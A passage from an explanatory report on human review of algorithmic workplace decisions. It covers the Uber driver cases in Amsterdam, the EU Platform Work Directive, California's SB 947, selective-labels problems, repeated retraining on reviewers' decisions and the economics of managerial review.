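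Fountain Court (2023), a set of barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, stresses that the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on "humans in the loop". The court did so because Uber had failed to show that its risk team read any of the cases it approved. It did not find that the team had in fact approved everything unread. A warehouse defending its dismissals under Article 22 would need records of what its managers checked, whom they spoke to and how often they changed the outcome.

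It is sensible to look for an interview, because it gives the reviewer a chance to learn something that is not in the data, but the test is imperfect. A manager can listen to a picker's account of the broken conveyor and sign the dismissal anyway, and a careful reviewer might clear a driver from the trip records without phoning anyone. Firms could also respond to the judgment by adding a scripted phone call that never changes the outcome.

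The court also ruled that Uber had to give the three drivers information about how it had reached the decisions. Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters evade detection, but the court found a complete refusal disproportionate. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023), a court ordered Uber in October 2023 to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

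Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticises the Amsterdam court for limiting this right to information to solely automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. Under the court's reading, a company that proves a human was involved also escapes the duty to explain the algorithm, even if the algorithm largely determined the decision.

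### An €825 million fine

Regulators can enforce Article 22 too. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated driver suspensions. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* describes the fine as the second-largest GDPR penalty ever. Uber said it would appeal.

The French regulator CNIL, which had received the original complaint, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud. The software also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. In the Amsterdam case, by contrast, Uber said two employees had approved each closure.

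The fine therefore does not show how regulators would treat a company whose staff approve every automated decision without reading it. It also came slowly after the complaint, which dates from 2020. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation covered Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022. A driver who lost an account in 2019 had probably found other work long before the regulator ruled.

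In a pending Dutch claim, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides, according to a court document published by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website. If the claim succeeds, it will extend Article 22 to decisions that software makes every few seconds. No company could have a person check each one, so Uber would have to change the system or show that an exception applied.

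### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers systems that support decisions as well as those that take them, which avoids the trouble with "solely". It applies to companies that organise work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Most of its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees. The directive does not cover conventional warehouses, however much software they use.

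Under the directive, only a human may restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, or make a decision that does equivalent harm. This rule covers temporary blocks of the kind Uber's software imposed. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the time the decision takes effect. It must also name a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts.

A worker who disagrees with a decision can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a reasoned written reply. If the original decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the decision, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. Read literally, these rules allow the correction deadline to pass before the reply is due. If a worker asks for a review 10 days after the decision, the platform can reply on time on day 24, ten days after the correction deadline.

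The directive also addresses some of the reasons reviewers approve decisions they doubt. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, and these staff must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing this job. A manager who expects four times as much trouble from a mistaken override as from a mistaken approval would need to be 80% sure that the software was wrong before overriding it. If legal protection halved the trouble she expected from a mistaken override, she would need to be only 67% sure. But an unspoken grudge or a missed promotion is hard to prove, so the law may not protect her that well.

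Reviewing decisions one at a time can leave a harmful system in place, as Green argued. The directive partly addresses this by making platforms evaluate the effects of their systems' decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or violations of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent them in future, which can mean changing or abandoning the system. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing a system. Platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must pay the reasonable costs of an expert to help the representatives.

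Some data are off limits even if a reviewer would approve their use. For example, platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while people are neither working nor offering to work.

The directive is weakest on dismissals. Its requirements for competence, authority and protection apply to staff who oversee and evaluate the system. It does not explicitly extend them to whoever decides on a dismissal, or specify how closely that person must examine the case. A team like Uber's could satisfy the wording by signing what the software proposed, although a court might well demand more, as the Amsterdam court did. The directive also does not require a different person to handle the worker's request for a review. The rights to an explanation and a review exclude "business users", a category that may include some self-employed platform workers.

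### Four countries out of 27

A directive generally binds a country's companies only once that country has written it into national law. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reported that all but four countries missed it. Haász (2026), summarising the same EUobserver investigation, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. A day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted only three, leaving out Lithuania.

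Around ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met some of the directive's requirements. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to implement it "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

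About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. Those in countries that are late in passing national rules to implement the directive usually cannot enforce it against a private company yet, but they can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly. Once national rules are in place, companies that breach the directive's rules on algorithms can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is also the upper limit under the GDPR.

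### California's SB 947

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill on automated management in 2025. According to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips (2026), he considered it too burdensome to make employers notify workers before using such software. The new bill, SB 947, requires notice only afterwards. It became law on 30 September 2026, and its main duties start on 1 July 2027 (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026).

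An employer's duties depend on how much it relied on the software. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), which describes the bill as the legislature passed it, explains that an employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. If it relies primarily on software, a human must corroborate the result. The employer must then tell the employee that it relied primarily on software and that a human reviewed the decision, and name someone to contact. The employee can also ask for a description of the personal data the software used.

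The duty to corroborate is more specific than anything in Article 22, but its weakness is that the reviewer can use the same data the software used instead of other relevant information, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. Suppose the warehouse program proposes a warning for the picker whose conveyor broke down. A manager could repeat the program's calculation and treat the matching result as corroboration. If the manager knew about the breakdown, they would have to reject the warning, because an employer may not rely on output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. But a manager who never asked what happened could let the warning through.

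An employer could also avoid these duties by claiming that the software was only one factor among several. That claim would be hard to believe if managers had approved every dismissal the software proposed for a year, but someone would have to collect the figures to show that they had.

Lawmakers weakened SB 947 as it went through the legislature. Earlier versions covered "deactivation", the platforms' term for closing a worker's account, and entitled workers to a copy of twelve months of their data. The final law refers only to employees and gives them a description of the data. An earlier version also let workers themselves sue for damages, but the final law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. SB 947 would therefore probably not help a Californian ride-hail driver in the same position as the drivers in Amsterdam unless the law treated that driver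 as an employee.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If an employer expected to be caught one time in 20, it would pay an average of $25 per skipped review, less than the cost of an hour of most managers' time. The commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement, which could cost the employer far more and probably do more to make it careful.

### Employers' objections

Employers' complaints about these laws mainly concern breadth, duplication, secrecy and cost. SB 947 covers tools that only help a human decide, including ordinary data analysis, and it applies to employers of any size. CDF Labor Law, which advises employers, notes that the bill's duties would add to the anti-discrimination rules for automated systems that California introduced in October 2025.

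The legislature addressed some of these objections. An employer that gives the notice required by SB 947 does not usually have to give a substantially similar one under another state law. The law does not stop aircraft and defence companies from using software they reasonably need to meet federal requirements. A union and an employer can also opt out through a collective agreement that expressly waives the law and meets certain other conditions.

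The objection to breadth is weaker against a duty to check dismissals than it was against the vetoed bill, which could have required notices about software that nobody used to punish anyone. If a warehouse with 300 workers dismisses 30 a year and each check takes two hours, the checks take 60 hours a year, or about a week and a half of one manager's time. Checking disciplinary warnings could be a heavier burden, because a program can propose dozens in a shift.

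Delay is a more serious objection to the Platform Work Directive. If a passenger reports an assault at 2 a.m., a platform may want to block the driver at once, but the directive requires a human to make that decision. A large platform can afford to keep someone on duty all night, but a small delivery company may struggle. An exception allowing short automatic blocks in emergencies, with a human decision required within a few hours, would have met this objection without giving up much protection.

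### Ordinary employees in Europe

The AI Act covers many European employees in conventional jobs, whom the Platform Work Directive does not protect. It classes AI as high-risk when employers use it to hire, promote or dismiss people, to monitor and evaluate their performance, or to allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard their output or stop them. Employers must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

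This duty concerns the system as a whole. It does not require a human to make each decision, and it gives workers no right to have a decision reviewed. Metikoš criticised the 2021 draft because it also gave affected people no right to an explanation. The final Act added this right for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

The AI Act also applies only to AI, so simple programs that follow fixed rules written by people may fall outside it. The warehouse software that divides items by hours and compares the result with 80 is probably such a program. The picker whose conveyor broke down might therefore have less protection than if the warehouse had used a sophisticated model.

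The oversight duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards that companies were meant to follow were not ready.

A Quality Jobs Act could fill some of these gaps. The Commission began consulting unions and employers about it in December 2025 and planned to propose it by the end of 2026. It would not bind employers until the European Parliament and national governments had agreed on a text. Most European employees who want a human to review an individual decision still depend on Article 22, national employment law and whatever their unions have negotiated.

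### Whether the duties work

There is very little evidence about whether these requirements on employers protect workers. The Amsterdam judgment shows that a court can recognize when a review is only nominal, but the case concerned four drivers. SB 947's duties have not taken effect, and the directive's deadline passed only days ago. Nobody has compared the number of wrongful dismissals before and after any of these laws.

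The experiments on reviewers suggest that a duty to look for information the software lacked is more promising than training or the authority to override. The Danish recruiters who could search beyond an AI's list produced the fairest lists of candidates. Training has had weak results, and giving people the authority to override software does not ensure that they override it in the right cases. SB 947 would be stronger if it required the reviewer to find at least one fact the software lacked. Protecting reviewers from retaliation addresses a plausible problem, but the experiments did not test that protection.

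The uneven start of the Platform Work Directive offers a chance to learn more, because large platforms use similar software across Europe. Researchers could compare how often platforms reverse their decisions to close accounts in the four punctual countries and in the late ones. Suppose the share rises from 4% to 9% in the punctual countries and from 4% to 6% in the late ones. The law's estimated effect would be

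(9 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 3 percentage points

As with override rates, more reversals would not prove that decisions had improved, so independent investigators would also have to re-examine a sample of cases, including some in which the driver never complained. They would need to start soon, before the late countries pass their own laws and can no longer serve as a comparison.

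## Whether human review improves the software over time

Supporters of hybrid management also hope that a manager's overrides will improve the software. If they do, a reviewer whose overrides do only a little good today could still be worth her salary.

The usual proposal is a feedback loop in which the manager records each override and the reason for it, and the firm tracks how the worker does afterwards. Somebody then works out why the program was wrong, and an engineer changes the program.

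### One override, step by step

Take the picker who averaged 75 items an hour because her conveyor stopped for two hours. Her manager cancels the warning and types "line 4 down, 10 to 12". Over the next month the picker averages 101, which suggests the manager was right. An analyst notices several similar overrides from that morning and finds that the program counts stoppages as working time. An engineer changes the program to subtract them, and the next breakdown produces no warnings.

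The feedback loop can fail at the start if a busy manager chooses "other" from a menu of reasons for an override. It can also fail if she corrects a picker's record before the program proposes anything, as some Amazon managers did, because there is then no override to learn from.

The outcome can mislead too, for instance if the picker had a good month because she moved to an easier line.

Finding the cause is probably the hardest step, because an override shows only that the manager disagreed. The program may have had bad data, a bad formula or a bad target, or the manager may have been wrong. *NPO* (2025), a design for software used in very large computing operations, treats every override as a high-confidence sign that the software was wrong. It assumes the feedback is trustworthy because those operations have formal procedures for escalating problems and investigating their causes. Most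 warehouses don't investigate cancelled warnings that thoroughly.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes medical software that accounts for differences between reviewers. The software would estimate how well each clinician can carry out a recommendation and offer extra help, such as a checklist, to those who may struggle. But the paper treats low override rates that are similar among more and less capable clinicians as a sign that the system works well. Override rates would also be low if clinicians had stopped checking the recommendations.

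Human review improves the software only if someone then changes it, and a supplier with hundreds of customers may not rewrite a formula for one warehouse. A fix can also cause new problems. For example, if the program subtracts all the time the belt is stopped, a picker can jam it on purpose to rest without penalty.

In the conveyor case, firms can learn from one well-explained override because anyone can check the arithmetic. Most wrong flags are less obvious, so firms have to look for patterns across many decisions to learn from them.

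### The workers nobody sees again

In the earlier example, a program flagged 1,000 workers for dismissal and was wrong about 100 of them. The careful reviewer reversed 60% of the wrong flags (c) and 5% of the right ones (f).

| | She reverses the flag | She upholds the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Flag was wrong | 60 | 40 |
| Flag was right | 45 | 855 |
| What the firm can observe later | How all 105 workers perform | Nothing about the 895 workers |

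This is the problem of selective labels. To learn, software needs "labels", which are the right answers for past cases. The firm gets them only for the 105 workers it kept, so it will eventually discover the reviewer's 45 mistaken reversals but not her 40 mistaken approvals.

A firm that takes its records at face value will therefore conclude that 43% of her overrides failed and that none of her approvals did. It may tell her to override less, although she made nearly as many mistakes by approving. The records would then give managers another reason to approve the program's proposals.

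Alexander D'Amour met the same problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer approved a loan, the company could see whether the borrower repaid it. When the officer refused a loan that software would have approved, nobody could tell whether the software was right. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), he notes that the mistakes the company could see mostly cost it money, while those it couldn't see mostly harmed applicants. The same is true of dismissals, where the unseen mistakes mostly harm workers.

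The gap also makes it hard to test a new version of the program on old cases. Suppose the new version would have kept 30 of the 895 dismissed workers and otherwise made the same decisions as the firm. It could make anywhere from 30 more correct decisions than the old arrangement, if all 30 would have worked well, to 30 fewer, if none would have. The firm cannot tell from the old records where in that range the true figure falls.

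D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses a randomised trial to measure whether people decide better with a program's advice than without it, even though some outcomes stay hidden. The method can only put bounds on how well the program would do alone.

Some kinds of worker may never appear among the observed outcomes. If managers uphold every flag for pickers with three unexplained absences, the firm has no record of any such picker who stayed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on observed outcomes has to extrapolate to such cases and may do so wrongly.

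Soft information is the best reason to have a manager review the flags, but it also makes the problem worse. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that an algorithm is harder to evaluate when the human decision-maker uses information the algorithm lacks. Suppose two pickers have identical records, and a manager spares one because she knows he was training recruits. His later success is weak evidence about the other picker, but nothing in the data distinguishes them.

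### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

A firm could deliberately keep some workers it would otherwise dismiss. Li, Raymond and Bergman studied a similar idea for job interviews in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), using past applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They compared a conventional algorithm, which picked the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired, with one that also gave extra credit to applicants whose chances were more uncertain. The second algorithm then added the results for the applicants it picked to its data.

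The researchers estimate that the company would have hired 27% of the applicants that the exploring algorithm chose to interview, 32% of those the conventional one chose, and 10% of those its human screeners chose. The exploring algorithm also raised the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those interviewed from 9.4% to 24.3%, while the conventional one cut it to 4.2%. Exploration therefore led to a slightly lower hiring rate in the short run than the conventional algorithm, but gave a chance to people whom that algorithm would have passed over. Nobody used either algorithm on live applicants, and the data included outcomes only for people the company had interviewed.

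Exploration costs more with dismissals. If the warehouse chain kept a random 100 of the 895 workers for another three months, it would expect to find that it had been about to wrongly dismiss only four or five of them. It would learn more by keeping the workers the program was least certain about. It should not experiment with forklift drivers who keep failing safety checks.

Differences in reviewers' strictness are another source of evidence. The company that Li and colleagues studied assigned applicants to screeners at random. Applicants selected by strict screeners did no better than those selected by lenient ones, so the strict screeners did not seem to be spotting hidden talent. A warehouse could assign flags to reviewers at random and track the workers whom only lenient reviewers spare. But a randomly chosen reviewer probably doesn't know the worker, and so lacks the soft information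 that makes a line manager's review valuable.

A third possibility is to trust experts where they agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines observed outcomes with experts' decisions to create training labels, partly for use in child protection hotlines. In simulations, including some with selective labels, this method worked best in every case except its known failure mode. The danger in practice is that experts can agree because they share a prejudice.

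### Treating the reviewer as the right answer

The simplest way to fill the gaps is to assume the reviewer was always right. The firm records that the 895 workers she dismissed deserved it and the 105 she spared did not, then retrains the program on all 1,000.

With the careful reviewer, 85 of those labels are wrong, because she let through 40 wrongful dismissals and reversed 45 correct flags. That is slightly better than the program's original 100 errors. If she reversed 10% of the correct flags instead of 5%, 130 labels would be wrong, and retraining on them would probably make the program worse.

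The firm could improve the labels considerably by tracking the workers she spared. If their performance shows whether they deserved dismissal, the firm can correct all of her mistaken reversals, which leaves 40 wrong labels with either reviewer. But all 40 mark good workers as deserving dismissal, so the program would still learn to repeat the mistakes that harm workers most.

### Packing boxes at Alibaba

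The best evidence that software can improve by learning from cases where people depart from its instructions comes from warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Its software told packers which items to put in which box, and in what order. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed them down.

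The researchers distinguished two reasons packers departed from the software's instructions. Sometimes a packer had information the software lacked and found a better solution. At other times the instructions were too complicated to follow exactly, or the packer didn't want to follow them. The original software was designed to waste as little space as possible, which could mean fitting awkwardly shaped items together like a puzzle.

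The new software predicted which packages packers would switch to a larger box, and recommended a larger box for those from the start. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. In another abstract of the paper, Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues report that the experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018.

Among the packages that Alibaba's new software targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Larger boxes can cost more, but Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the time saved outweighed that cost, and that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

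Alibaba's software learned from workers' departures from packing instructions, which differ in important ways from managers' reviews of decisions about workers. It learned to predict what packers would do, whether or not they were right. This was useful because the best box in theory doesn't help if the packer swaps it for another, and Alibaba could check the result by timing the packing.

A program that learned to predict a manager's overrides could stop proposing the warnings she would cancel. That would help the pickers if she cancels warnings because of stoppages, but if she cancels them to protect her friends, the program would learn to favor her friends. Her override rate would fall in both cases, so the firm would need an independent measure of who deserved a warning to tell whether the program had improved. Such a measure is much harder to get than a packing time.

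### Where repeated retraining leads

A firm that retrains its software once will probably do it again. The reviewer's next decisions will then respond to a program that already reflects her last ones. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, model this process. In simplified form, the quality of each version is

u(t + 1) = u(t) + δ(t)

where u(t) is how good the current version's recommendations are, and δ(t) is what people add to them, or take away, when they make the final decision. The next version copies those decisions, so it starts from the quality that people and software reached together.

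A stable point is a level of quality that stays the same in every later version. It occurs where people no longer make the recommendations better or worse on average, so δ is zero or too small to matter. The quality at a stable point can be low. If there are several stable points, the one a firm reaches can depend on how good its first version was.

The warehouse example shows how a firm can end up at a poor one. Suppose each new version of the software copies the reviewer's decisions perfectly and then recommends whether to dismiss or keep each of about 1,000 similar workers. The reviewer still corrects 60% of the wrong recommendations and still overturns the same share of correct ones as before.

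| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Careful reviewer (f = 5%) | Hasty reviewer (f = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 100 |
| Second version | 85 | 130 |
| Third version | 80 | 139 |
| Fourth version | 78 | 142 |
| Stable point | 77 | 143 |

At the stable point, the share of recommendations that are wrong is

p = f/(c + f)

At this point, her overrides correct as many decisions as they spoil, so the override condition is no longer met. Even the careful reviewer improves the software only until her own review stops helping. If she gets lazier and looks at half as many cases, c and f both halve. The stable point stays the same, but the software takes longer to reach it. If automation bias makes her miss more of the wrong recommendations while she spoils as many right ones as before, the stable point gets worse.

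The firm could easily fail to notice which column it is in. If it tests each new version against the reviewer's past decisions, both programs get a perfect score every time. Sühr and colleagues therefore recommend having outside experts verify decisions before training on them, or following up cases to see who was right. At a minimum, they would train only on decisions the firm has good reason to trust.

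They also ran an experiment with 1,408 people in the United Kingdom. Participants tried to pack the most valuable load from 18 items under a weight limit. The task is hard for people, but a computer can find the best answer, so the researchers knew how good every attempt was. Some participants worked alone, and others saw recommendations from one of six models, whose solutions averaged between 72% and 92% of the maximum value.

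People working alone reached about 91%. They reached 89% with the weakest model, which scored 72% on its own, and just under 93% with the best. The gain over the best model was too small to distinguish from zero, so Sühr and colleagues estimate that repeated retraining would settle at around 92%. That would be a good result for a firm that starts with a weak model, but it is only about one percentage point better than people working alone.

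Participants lowered the result by sometimes submitting a worse solution than the model's, even though the screen showed the value of both. Paying reviewers more probably would not fix this, since larger bonuses did not improve the performance of people working without a model.

The experiment did not test the full loop, because the researchers trained the six models on the best solutions rather than on participants' answers. It also probably makes human review look more effective than it would be in a workplace, because someone packing a knapsack can see at once what her choice is worth, while a manager who approves a dismissal may never learn whether it was the right decision.

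A field experiment on a short-video app shows that this kind of feedback can make a real system worse at its task. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied reminders meant to get people to stop watching and go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% instead. The app's algorithm learned from this behaviour and reinforced the habit, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. The users were not reviewing anything, but something similar could happen in a workplace. If warnings make pickers skip their breaks, a program retrained on their faster work rates may treat skipped breaks as normal.

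### Recent deployments

Newer systems have improved with human feedback, mostly where the person giving it could judge the answer immediately. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of one such system with 40 customer support agents at Airbnb, the home-rental company. The software gave the agent two possible replies to each customer. The agent chose the better one, said whether they would use it and why, rated the documents it was based on, and pointed out any missing information. Collecting feedback during live work, rather than separately, cut the time Airbnb needed to update its models from three months to weeks.

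Feedback from more than 5,000 cases raised the share of relevant documents that the software found from 63% to 71%. Its replies also became more helpful, and agents used them 4.5% more often. But the older kind of feedback had already raised the share of documents found to 67%, so collecting feedback during live work accounted for only about half of that gain.

The pilot also shows that such feedback needs checking. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to filter out unreliable examples, which removed about a third of those meant for training the part that wrote replies. Training on the agents' stated preferences alone made replies more helpful but their citations less accurate. Using only replies that agents had adopted fixed the citations but made the replies somewhat less helpful.

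Timing mattered for one kind of feedback, reports of missing information. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the reports agents made during the conversation and 63.9% of those they made afterwards. When a warehouse manager cancels the warning because the conveyor stopped, she should likewise record the reason then, not at the end of the week.

Agents gave feedback on about 11 cases a day without losing productivity, though Zhao and colleagues warn that the agents could tire of it over a longer period. Voluntary feedback can be scarce. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) reports that an AI assistant serving more than 30,000 employees at Nvidia, the chipmaker, collected just 495 negative responses in three months. Engineers still used the feedback to improve the system. They also replaced the model that directs questions to the right part of the system with one a tenth of the size, which was 96% accurate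 and much faster.

People can also learn from exchanging feedback with software. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises work by Te'eni and colleagues (2025), who built a system in which people and software gave each other feedback while sorting messages from online forums about hacking and drug trafficking. Both got better at sorting the messages over eight rounds.

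These deployments make it more believable that human review improves the software over time, but they are weak evidence that the same holds for dismissals. A support agent can check a suggested reply against the refund policy, while a manager has nothing comparable to consult when judging whether a warehouse picker will improve.

### Changing the design before anyone is flagged

Overrides can improve the software only after it has made mistakes about real people. A firm could avoid some of those mistakes by asking workers about the design before it starts using the software.

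The OECD tested this in three German manufacturing firms. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system. The researchers could change the system in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works councils, which represent employees in German firms, then discussed how it should operate.

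The participants agreed on a design that they believed would keep the firm's productivity gains and make the jobs better. They were judging a simulation, so their view does not establish that either benefit would last in a working factory. Three firms in one industry and one country are also a small sample, and firms that volunteer for such an experiment may have unusually good relations with their staff. Milanez calls for studies with more participants, industries and countries.

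Larger surveys have found similar results. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace*, which covers manufacturing and finance in seven countries, found that workers reported better outcomes where employers consulted them about AI. But employers who consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways.

Consulting workers can also be a formality, just as a manager's review can. The INCODING research project studied a manufacturer and a delivery service in Germany and found that neither works council could analyse and shape the technology. The delivery service's works council said managers were informally using the data to discipline workers, which management denied. *Between control and participation* (2025) describes a conventional workplace where a system concentrated knowledge among fewer people and left workers with less power, even though managers had not set out to build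 a surveillance system.

Workers' representatives with the expertise can raise problems that never show up in an override log, such as a target that causes back injuries.

Overrides can expose problems that the representatives did not foresee. A firm could therefore give a joint design committee the override log every few months, with workers' names removed. If managers had cancelled 40 warnings because conveyors had stopped, the committee could demand a change to the formula without waiting for a manager to risk asking for one.

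## Whether firms will keep paying for human managers

Software tends to get better and cheaper, while managers' salaries usually rise. A firm that now leaves decisions to its managers may therefore be tempted to cut the time they spend on each one, or to employ fewer managers.

### What a thousand reviews cost

In the warehouse chain example, a program flags 1,000 workers for dismissal, 100 of them wrongly. Reviewing every flag takes managers about 333 hours at 20 minutes each, or about 33 hours at two minutes each.

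A manager who has 20 minutes to review a flag can open the conveyor's fault log and ask the worker what happened, but in two minutes she can only read the screen and sign. If a firm gives the same manager more flags, her review can therefore become nominal without the firm ever deciding that it should.

The table assumes an hour of a manager's time costs the firm $50. The slower reviewer performs like the careful one described earlier, and the faster reviewer's results are a guess.

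| | 20 minutes a flag | Two minutes a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the review | $16,700 | $1,700 |
| Wrongful dismissals prevented | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right flags reversed | 45 of 900 | 9 of 900 |

The slower review costs an extra $15,000 and prevents 50 more wrongful dismissals, or $300 each. With it, the firm also keeps 36 more workers it should have dismissed. If each of those mistakes costs the firm a third as much as a wrongful dismissal, the slower review saves money overall when a wrongful dismissal costs more than about $395. Recruiting and training a replacement could easily cost more than that, even without a legal claim.

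A firm might still choose the faster review because this year's budget shows the $15,000 but not the 50 good workers the firm loses.

More accurate software makes the slow review harder to justify. If only 10 of the 1,000 flags are wrong, the careful reviewer prevents six wrongful dismissals, at nearly $2,800 each, but also reverses about 50 correct flags. Even if her time were free, she would do more good than harm only if a wrongful dismissal were more than eight times as bad as failing to dismiss a correctly flagged worker. Workers might well think it is, but few firms would.

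A firm that will pay for only 33 hours of review could use them to check 100 flags for 20 minutes each. If the program can pick out the 100 least certain flags, and 40 of them are wrong, the careful reviewer would prevent 24 wrongful dismissals and reverse three right flags, which is much better than skimming all 1,000. But the program would not pick out the flag on a picker whose conveyor stopped, because her recorded average really was 75 items an hour. The firm should therefore also review some flags chosen at random.

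Even the slow review takes less than a fifth of one manager's working year, so the main reason to employ a manager for every fifteen pickers has to be relational work. The firm could have one specialist review every flag in the chain, but the specialist would not have been there when the conveyor stopped.

### Why better software can make a manager try less

Managers have less reason to check software as it improves, so a firm may also have to reconsider who gets the final say. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans (2020) analyse an employer's choice between giving the final say to a person or an AI. The AI's choices match the employer's goals more closely, but the person may find information the AI lacks if she has a reason to look. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), Athey presented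 the paper as a response to firms' need to motivate people differently when AI does part of their job.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let a be the share of cases in which the software finds the firm's best option. The manager can investigate and find the option she likes best, which is worth 1 to her. The software's choice is worth only α to her. If the software has authority, her findings matter only when it has no answer, so what she expects to gain by finding out is

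1 − a

If she has authority, she is in the position of the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, and expects to gain

1 − aα

Both amounts shrink as the software improves, but the first shrinks faster. The table sets α at 0.5 and assumes that her chance of finding an answer equals her expected gain. The software's choice is worth 100 to the firm, and hers is worth 80.

| | Software never has an answer | Software has an answer in 60% of cases | Software has an answer in 90% of cases |
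|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she finds an answer if the software has authority | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that she finds an answer if she has authority | 100% | 70% | 55% |
| Average value to the firm if the software has authority | 80 | 72.8 | 90.8 |
| Average value to the firm if she has authority | 80 | 74 | 84.5 |

With the 60% software, the firm does slightly better by leaving the manager in charge, because she tries harder. It would do better still without the software, since the software's answers don't make up for the effort she stops making when she has them. With the 90% software, the firm should let the software decide.

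These numbers are invented, but Athey, Bryan and Gans reach similar conclusions in their model. An employer who needs a person's effort is more likely to give that person the final say and to invest less in making the AI reliable, and may even choose a biased AI. In the simplified version, a lower α encourages effort because a manager who dislikes the software's choices has more reason to look for an alternative.

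A firm that deliberately bought worse software would find it hard to defend that choice to a picker the software wrongly flagged. Planted errors would probably keep managers alert at less cost. The model is more useful as a warning that a sensible arrangement can stop being sensible. As a approaches 1, the firm loses its reason to keep the manager in charge, unless she knows things the software can never learn.

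### Who handles the exceptions

Supporters of hybrid management often expect software to do the routine work and people to handle the exceptions. Luis Garicano's 2000 theory of knowledge hierarchies explains why firms divided work this way among people long before AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to the theory.

In the theory, workers meet problems of varying difficulty. A worker with knowledge z can solve a share z of them alone and takes the rest to a more knowledgeable "solver". Each request uses up h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. The solver's time runs out when the number of workers, n, satisfies

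h × n × (1 − z) = 1

If h is 0.5 and workers solve 80% of their problems, one solver can support 10 workers. If they solve 90%, the solver can support 20. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job similarly in 1924, saying he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions."

Ide and Talamàs then let firms rent AI agents that all have the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can do routine work or act as solvers, and their effect on people depends on their level of knowledge. "Basic" AI has about as much knowledge as the workers did, and it pushes some people out of routine work and into solving problems. "Advanced" AI has as much knowledge as the solvers did, and it pushes some of them back into routine work, while the least knowledgeable workers take their problems to AI. The most knowledgeable people still handle the exceptions, including those the AI agents cannot solve.

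AI's effect on spans of control also depends on how much the AI knows. In Ide and Talamàs's illustrative economy, the formula gives the most knowledgeable solver a span of about 8.5 workers before AI. With basic AI, that solver supervises AI agents that need more help than the people did, and the span falls to about 3.5. With advanced AI, it rises to about 13, and everyone else who remains a solver also has a larger span than before. These spans, however, count AI agents as well as people.

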